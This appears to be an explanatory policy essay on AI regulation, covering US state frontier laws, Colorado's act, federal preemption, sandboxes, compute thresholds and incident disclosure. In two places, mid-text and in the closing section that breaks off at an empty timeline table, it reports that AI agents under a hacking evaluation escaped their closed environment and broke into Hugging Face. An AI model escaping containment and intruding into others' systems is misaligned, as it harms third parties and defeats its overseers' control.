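Countries may be somewhat better than states at learning from one another. Callander and Harstad cite research by Buera, Monge-Naranjo and Primiceri, who attribute most of the late twentieth century's movement towards market policies to learning from similar countries. But those governments had decades of economic growth figures to look at, and no government publishes a comparable figure for AI safety.

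### Three frontier laws with one design

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three as sharing a design built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and considers mandatory transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* sets out where they differ:

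| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Developers file ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The audit is the only real difference in approach. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators moved from liability towards transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Because the bill never became law, legislators learned from it what a governor would sign but could not learn whether liability makes AI safer.

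Illinois legislators also didn't wait for results. They passed their law about five months after California's took effect in January 2026, and before New York's had started. Democrats controlled the government in all three states, which fits DellaVigna and Kim's findings, but three states are too few to test a pattern. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, written by opponents of such laws, argues that states are copying one another's mistakes.

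The three laws also cover the same few companies, which sell the same models in every state. If incidents become rarer, nobody will be able to tell which law caused the decline, and there is no unregulated group for comparison. Narrower questions are easier to answer. When a company reports one incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, officials can compare the two reports to see how much less accurate the earlier one is. Auditors in Illinois can check statements that the same company published in California.

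An article in the Harvard JOLT Digest proposes that law schools evaluate state AI laws against objective criteria set before the evaluation period starts. This seems cheap and sensible, and setting the criteria in advance would make it harder for a law's supporters to choose a flattering measure later.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus, in American state bills and in Europe, that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, though definitions and scope still vary. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the way California carries out its law to affect AI governance around the world. Governments can come to agree by learning from one another, by imitating one another or by reaching the same idea separately, and political scientists find these hard to tell apart. If most governments adopt the same framework within a few years,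 they will have few alternatives to compare it with.

### Colorado's unfinished experiment

Colorado chose a different design, so its results would have been more informative. Its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was one of the first broad state laws on AI. Like the EU's AI Act, it focused on "high-risk" systems. Companies that used AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and education would have had to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats some groups unfairly.

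According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Colorado's AI act was due to start in February 2026, but legislators moved the date to 30 June. The act also faced industry criticism and a legal challenge involving xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May, Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the original act never took effect.

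Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It mainly requires companies to notify people and keep documentation, rather than to take steps against discrimination. People who receive an unfavourable decision can correct wrong personal information and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the law exempts many industries and that only the attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general must write detailed rules before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could still delay that date.

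Federal pressure contributed to the retreat. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order under which states could lose federal funds if their AI laws conflict with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the order weakened legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, though it did not stop the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

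Colorado's legislators therefore changed the act before they had any results. They learned what companies objected to and how the act might fare in court, which is useful for drafting, but not whether the original duties would have reduced discrimination or what compliance would actually have cost. The EU has postponed its own duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so we do not yet know how well either of the two best-known laws of this type works.

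Colorado's replacement law could be a better experiment, because hiring and lending decisions affect identifiable people and researchers could compare Colorado's decisions with those in neighbouring states. But individuals cannot sue under the new law, so few court cases will reveal its failures, and researchers will depend heavily on the information the attorney general collects.

### One rule for the whole country?

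Supporters of preemption think the burdens of letting each state set its own AI rules outweigh the lessons. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls a patchwork of state laws "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", citing American experience with other digital technologies. Companies have to track bills in up to fifty state legislatures, pay lawyers to interpret similar terms that states define differently, and sometimes build separate versions of a product.

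How serious this is depends on which laws one counts. The Institute for Family Studies reviewed 276 AI-related state bills that had become law, but these include research budgets and bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The three frontier laws differ but don't conflict, since a company that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford the paperwork. A small firm that sells pricing or hiring software in thirty states has more reason to complain. R Street counted more than 50 proposals to regulate algorithmic pricing in 2025.

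A stronger argument is that a state's rules can affect people outside its borders. A developer is unlikely to train one model for California and another for Texas, so California's rules can change the product that Texans use, and Texans cannot vote out California's legislators. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, concludes that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. A writer in Lawfare adds that a bad state experiment can do permanent damage. If only established companies can afford to comply, newcomers may never enter the market, even if the law is later repealed.

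The same facts also support state action. If a California safety rule prevents a catastrophe, Texans benefit without sharing the burden of the rule, so California has too little reason to write strict rules, much as Rose-Ackerman's governors have too little reason to experiment. This is a reason to have some kind of national standard, but not to forbid state standards before a national one exists. The Senate seems to have recognized this in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

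The most detailed attempt at a compromise is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would turn much of the three states' common design into federal law and add regular audits by licensed organisations. In exchange, states could not pass or enforce laws that specifically regulate the *development* of AI models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, they could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, and general laws and common-law claims would survive. The restriction on states would end after three years.

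Colorado's new law would probably survive under this division, while the California, New York and Illinois laws would largely be overridden. The Future of Privacy Forum expects disputes over laws that don't fit neatly into either category. A state rule about how companies offer chatbots to the public seems to regulate deployment, but if a company can comply only by training its model differently, a court might decide that the rule regulates development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

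In Callander and Harstad's terms, the draft would pick the tournament's winner too early, because Illinois had only just passed its audit requirement and nobody knew how well California's reports were working. A three-year freeze is much easier to correct than a ten-year one, and because it ends automatically, states would regain their powers even if Congress did nothing. But for those three years, officials could no longer compare California's reporting deadline with New York's, and every mistake in the federal version would apply nationwide. The draft partly makes up for this by letting state attorneys general receive incident and audit reports, so states could still monitor the federal system, though they could not change it.

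Later federal proposals have treated state AI laws differently. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. By the end of November, however, Congress was weighing a "floor", a national minimum that leaves stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

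Under a national minimum, a stricter state can show that the minimum is too weak, but no state can show that a looser rule would have been just as safe. Congress could fix this with waivers that let a state try another way of reaching the same goal, provided that it measures the outcome. The 1996 reform of American welfare drew on trials that states ran under such waivers. Some of these trials randomly assigned families to the old or the new rules.

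### Sandboxes as designed experiments

A regulatory sandbox avoids some of the problems of comparing whole states, because the regulator chooses the participants, limits and measurements in advance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known one in 2016. The sandbox let firms test new financial products on a limited number of real customers, with safeguards agreed with the regulator. In the first year, the authority accepted 50 of 146 applications, and 41 firms ran tests. In 2017, the authority reported that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch.

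That figure is weak evidence that the sandbox helped, because the regulator had picked promising firms. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) made a better comparison. Groups of firms entered at different times, so the researchers could compare firms already inside with similar firms that were not. Entry raised the capital a firm attracted by about 15% and its probability of raising any capital by about 50%. The researchers attribute this partly to investors knowing more about the firms and partly to lower regulatory costs.

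This is good evidence that sandboxes help young companies raise money, but not that customers ended up safer or that the regulator wrote better rules. Investors may also take admission as official approval, which could make it awkward for the regulator to reject the product later.

The EU's AI Act requires sandboxes in every member state. A developer agrees on a plan with the national authority, tests its system for a limited time and receives a report on what happened. If the developer follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no fines for breaking the act, but it still has to pay for any harm it causes other people.

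Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, see these trials as a way to settle what the act's broad requirements mean in practice. Developers try to turn a legal phrase into a technical test, national authorities and standards bodies collect the results, and the European Commission can then adjust the rules or guidance. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that this process needs some legal uncertainty, because there would be nothing to work out if the Commission fixed every detail at the start. They accept that uncertainty also makes companies hesitate to invest. A shortage of technical standards has already helped delay the high-risk duties, so there is probably more uncertainty now than learning requires.

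With sandboxes across 27 countries, Europe could compare more methods than any single regulator could. The value of the comparison depends largely on whether the authorities record the same things. The act also lets them publish a developer's final report only if the developer agrees, and companies will be more willing to publish successes than failures.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a narrower trial that lets an AI system from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Supervision loosens in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), an article in Becker's Hospital Review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after it is made, and after that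 physicians check a weekly sample.

The early stages can measure how often physicians disagree with the AI, and they catch most mistakes before or soon after they reach a patient. But these stages include too few patients to rule out rare harms. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of 500 does, it could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one in 170. That risk may be acceptable for mild acne creams, but it would not be for a blood thinner, so success in this pilot would not justify using the same three stages for riskier drugs.

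Two changes would make the pilot more informative. Utah could collect the same measurements from similar patients who saw a doctor, because an error rate of 2% is hard to interpret without the doctors' rate. It could also tie each stage to the results. According to Becker's, the stages depend on the number of patients, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit that would rise only as evidence of safety came in.

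### Harms that no local trial can contain

If Nolla's system chooses the wrong cream, a patient in Utah gets a rash, and the state can stop the pilot the same day. Most failures of hiring software or a school tutoring program are also local, although people may take longer to notice them. Brandeis's argument works best for these uses, and they are mostly what the Great American AI Act would leave to the states.

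Some harms would spread even from a small trial. If an AI prescribed antibiotics too freely, resistant bacteria would develop over years and travel with the people who carried them, and a study of 500 patients would not detect this.

The problem is most serious for frontier models. If a state let a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model, people anywhere could download it, so everyone would be exposed to the risk. A model that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons would also endanger people outside the state. Even a closed test may affect outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another company, during a cybersecurity evaluation. States can still compare procedures for these models, such as how quickly developers report incidents. But a state cannot try out a looser limit on catastrophic risk by itself, because people in other states and countries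 would share the losses without having agreed to the trial.

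## Do compute thresholds go out of date faster than they can be changed?

A law on dangers that cross borders has to identify the few models that could cause them, preferably before anyone releases them. Most legislators have used a compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure as in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is ten times lower. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise.

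*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives several reasons for using training compute. Developers have to arrange for chips before training starts, so they can estimate the total compute in advance, and a company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Nobody can measure a model's abilities or count its users that early. Larger training runs had also tended to produce more capable models. Because large runs are expensive, a compute threshold exempts universities and small firms without having to define a small firm. Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is only a crude proxy for risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar point about thresholds in general, which divide developers sharply into two groups even though most risks vary continuously.

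### Six operations per parameter per token

For a language model, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used this formula to estimate the training compute of 809 models.

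| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Below | Below |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above | Below |

The larger model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's line.

The formula covers only the main training run. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore later fine-tuning, which usually added about 1% to the total. That advice is outdated because developers now put much more computation into post-training, the stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of GPT-5, which took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both count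 fine-tuning. Counting it makes the total more complete but harder to estimate in advance.

### How quickly the line loses its meaning

Suppose legislators set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP because they think models trained with that much compute are becoming dangerous. Developers then find ways to get the same abilities with less compute, but the legal threshold stays the same.

Better algorithms and better data account for much of this. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest models that could reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold in their data, which run from late 2022 to March 2025.

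Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, can also keep a model below a compute threshold that the larger one crossed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. New York legislators tried to close this gap in an early version of the RAISE Act, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

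A developer can also use more compute for inference, which means running a finished model, by letting it reason for longer or try several answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing thresholds and finds that all of them depend on training compute and none on inference compute. A model could therefore become much more capable in use without getting any closer to a threshold.

The decay from better training methods is the easiest to calculate. An older Epoch AI estimate, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Two years contain three such halvings, so a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would take

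10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP

at the end. To keep covering that capability, legislators would have to lower the line to an eighth of its original level.

The latest published estimate, from October 2026, is slightly slower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts efficiency progress at 0.92 log points a year, which is about 2.5-fold a year, or a halving every nine months. However, half the weight in this average goes to the falling price of running models, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Some recent estimates for training alone are much higher. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold or 60-fold a year for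 2023 to 2025, depending on how the trends are averaged.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What took 10²⁶ FLOP takes, after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 27 months |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 30 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 1 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| MIRI's higher figure | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

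The estimates differ so much because developers often keep their training compute secret and models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, leaving few data points for each trend. Epoch AI also suspects many of the gains come from better data, or from a handful of algorithms that help more as training runs get larger. If so, a trend measured on large models may not hold for small ones.

This uncertainty is a problem for any plan to lower the threshold automatically each year, because a fixed schedule would write one guess into law. Over two years, Epoch AI's range would mean dividing the threshold by anything from 4 to 2,500.

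### Up or down?

The threshold may need to go up rather than down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, the leading models in two years will use about 25 times as much compute as today's. A threshold that only the leading models cross today will by then also cover many ordinary models, some of them from small firms.

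Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is for. If legislators worry about a fixed level of ability, such as real help with making a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to reach that level. If they worry about whichever models are most advanced, because nobody yet knows what those can do, it should rise. Heim and Koessler read the EU's act as having this second purpose, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. *The Closing Window* (2026) focuses on a fixed level of ability and warns that lowering the threshold will eventually stop working. If a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, regulators could hardly monitor everyone who owned one.

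### SB 1047 and DeepSeek

In its final form, California's SB 1047 covered a new model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computation cost more than $100 million. Winter and Bullock think the cost test was probably there to reassure start-ups, and note that earlier drafts had a definition that regulators could update more easily. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

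In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. Winter and Bullock conclude that the $100 million test would have been more or less obsolete within months of the bill passing, and that replacing it would have required a new bill.

DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying the chip-hours in the final run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure left out earlier research, trial runs, salaries and the further training that turned the base model into R1, so it doesn't show that a newcomer could have built R1 for $6 million. But SB 1047 would also have counted only the cost of the computation used in training, so including DeepSeek's research budget would have made no difference under the bill.

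Dropping the cost test would not have brought R1 under the bill either, because its training took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twenty-fifth of the bill's compute threshold. To cover R1, a regulator would have needed the power to change both the cost and compute thresholds, and a reason to think that a model of R1's ability should be covered.

A cost test also goes out of date faster than a compute test, because chips get cheaper in addition to algorithms improving. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the same money buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $59 million in two years. If algorithms also became more efficient at the rate Tadepalli uses, training a model of the same ability would cost about $9 million by then.

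### Who can move the line

| | Who decides | Procedure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | European Commission | A delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new vote on the whole law | Normally three months for objections, or six if Parliament or the Council extends the period, after however long the Commission takes to draft it |
| California | Legislature and governor | A new statute | Usually about a year |
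| New York | Legislature and governor | A new statute | Several months to more than a year |

The EU has the quickest formal procedure. *Article 51* of the act requires the European Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Under *Article 97*, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body can block the change. If both say early that they won't object, it can take effect sooner.

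Yet the Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025, Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. In October, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended regular reviews in a study for the Commission's research centre. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. As of 27 July 2026, the official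 text still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

At Tadepalli's rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a fifth during a three-month objection period, which is tolerable. Over the year from Bertuzzi's first report to the July text, it falls by 60%, or by 90% at Epoch AI's rate. Most of the delay came before the formal procedure began. Officials had known for at least a year that the threshold was out of date, but the governments pressing for change wanted to raise it, while the falling compute requirements would suggest lowering it.

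California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect the following January. An urgent bill can take effect at once if two-thirds of legislators agree. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* records that New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor did not sign it until December. A state that needs a year to amend its threshold would fall behind by a factor of 2.5 on Tadepalli's estimate and 10 on Epoch AI's, even if officials noticed the problem immediately.

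### Other ways to decide who is covered

**A threshold on the company** is the most predictable alternative. California already uses annual revenue to decide which developers have heavier duties, and a company knows its revenue. Such a test doesn't weaken when algorithms improve. It also avoids a problem that Winter and Bullock find in the EU's act, where developers often can't tell when changes to an existing model make it a new one. But a revenue test would miss a well-funded laboratory that had built a dangerous model and had few customers. A test based on research spending would catch that laboratory, but it would lead to arguments over which spending counts.

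**A threshold on measured capability** is closer to the danger itself. The EU's act already lets the Commission designate a model below the compute line if its capabilities or impact are comparable with those of models above it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a biological model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. (Biden's order had a separate line of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.)

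With a capability test, though, a developer may not know which duties apply until it has paid to train the model. The result can depend on which test the regulator chooses, how hard the testers try and whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test. Capability tests also go out of date, and officials have to replace them once most models pass. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* examines another possible measure, the number of users. This measure suits harms that grow with a model's popularity, such as bias, but nobody knows the number before release.

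**A definition in agency rules**, which Winter and Bullock favour, could use any of these measures and is usually quicker to revise than a statute. It gives companies less certainty, since it may change while they are planning or training a model.

The European delay, like OSHA's, suggests that an agency needs a deadline for reviewing a threshold as well as the power to change it. Legislators could require the agency to decide every year whether to change the threshold and to publish its reasons, even when it leaves the threshold where it is. They could also set the range within which the agency may move it, so that companies would know roughly what to expect.

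### A filter for attention or a trigger for heavy duties?

An outdated threshold matters less if crossing it has modest consequences. When a developer only has to notify a regulator and test its model, mistakenly including a harmless model creates a fairly small burden, so legislators can set the threshold low. Heim and Koessler recommended using compute this way, as a first filter, with tests then determining which safeguards a model needed. Developers might have to take some precautions from the start, but could drop them if the model turned out to be safe.

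Mertens and colleagues' findings support this use. Training compute explained 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models in their data, so a high compute threshold would have covered most of those models. The link is probably weaker now, because much of the recent growth in post-training came after their data end in March 2025.

The same study gives a good reason not to attach heavy duties to compute alone. After allowing for developer and release period, the researchers found that models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient at turning compute into performance as those near the bottom. An expensive safeguard required at 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore apply to some weak models and miss some stronger ones trained with less compute. It would also give developers a reason to stay just under the threshold, for instance by distilling a larger model or relying more on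 inference. CERRE (2025), a European think tank, objects more generally that thresholds based on a single measure depart from technological neutrality, the principle that rules should not depend on the technical method a company uses.

A compute threshold can still miss a dangerous model that falls below it, and then nobody has a duty to examine that model. Regulators could reduce this risk by testing a sample of models below the threshold each year. American officials could sensibly start with models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, because developers already have to test these for the EU. If the tests keep revealing serious dangers, the American threshold is too high. If they reveal none for several years, the EU could probably raise its own threshold.

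## Does disclosure bring errors to light in time?

The lightest duty a law can impose on the developers it covers is to share what they know. They can publish it or report it in confidence to an authority. Publication suits mistakes that outsiders can recognise from documents, such as a missing safeguard, a weak test or a broken promise. Rivals, journalists and researchers can all check the documents, so nobody has to rely on one agency to read carefully. But companies rarely want to publish an embarrassing near miss, and publishing an unrepaired security hole would help attackers. A confidential report can cover both, though it achieves little if the official who receives it does nothing.

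### What developers have to disclose

Of the three state laws on frontier models, only California's SB 53 was in force in 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses both kinds of disclosure:

| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Everyone | Reviewed at least once a year |
| Transparency report on a new model | Everyone | No later than the model's release |
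| Summary of catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
| Report of a critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

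The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law lets the company choose these measures, but the company must then follow its framework and must not make materially false statements about it. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the emergency office will send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary with names removed.

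The New York and Illinois laws, with their 72-hour reporting deadlines, both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the 72 hours in Illinois start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait until it is certain. New York created an office in its financial regulator that can write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. That may let the state fix some mistakes in its law without a new statute.

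In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and, normally before release, a report on each model. Their first report of an incident is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the problem. The public sees less than in California, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce risk.

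OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

All these duties rely on companies to admit what they know, so whistleblowers matter. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

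But SB 53 protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Unless the company has broken the law, their warning must concern a danger from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Other engineers who notice something odd in an experiment have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Illinois has its own protections for AI employees. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on whistleblowers, so employees in New York depend on general labour law.

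There has been little enforcement of SB 53 so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI had promised in its own framework. OpenAI disputes this, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026). The group could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and its assessment of the model. Outsiders cannot check incident reports this way. At an August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

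### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly after air traffic control cleared them to approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots about the mistake, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

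The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA cannot punish pilots, and the FAA agreed not to use a report against a pilot unless it concerned an accident or a crime.

A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days avoids a fine or suspension, as long as the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source. Although this immunity is limited, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent the system about two million reports, recently roughly 100,000 a year.

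Analysts with aviation experience read the reports, sometimes telephone the person who sent one, and then remove the names. If they see a hazard, such as a confusing chart or a badly placed runway sign, they alert whoever can fix it, usually the FAA, a manufacturer or an airport. They also put many reports in a public database and discuss some in a monthly newsletter, so that other crews can learn from them. NASA cannot order changes, but its alerts work because the recipients have the authority to act and would find it hard to explain after a crash why they had ignored one.

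Voluntary reports are good for finding problems, but they don't reliably show how common those problems are, because a rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more candid.

Regulators can also have the information and fail to act on it in time. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had the data but had not acted on the pattern.

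AI companies are much like United and TWA in 1974, since one may discover a danger that the others are about to meet. An independent body that collects reports could warn the others. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, because readers could often guess which of the few frontier developers had sent a report. It may therefore be more practical to protect the individual engineers who report, and to promise companies only that promptly reporting a near miss will not itself lead to a fine.

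### A public list of toxic releases

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories had to estimate how much of each of some 300 chemicals they released each year, and EPA published the figures. The inventory set no limits on releases.

The figures nevertheless had an effect. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Konar and Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by about 45%.

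Some of that decline did not reflect a real fall in releases. Factories could change how they estimated their releases, and those that used less than a certain amount of a chemical did not have to report it. Lori Bennear (2008) calculated that this cut-off could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with EPA's own air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always show up in the air. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reports also suggested inaccurate figures. Other rules, including the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, cut pollution during the same years. Publication probably reduced pollution, but by much less than the reported decline.

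Even rough figures in pounds let a newspaper rank the factories in its area. AI disclosures have no common unit. One company may report the results of a hacking test and another may describe its review process, so a reader cannot tell which has the safer model. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune that the law's minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company may also have reason to look less closely for risks. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that if a duty to report begins only with a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, a company that assesses less will have less to report.

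### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer accompanying technical report let readers trace who knew what and when.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
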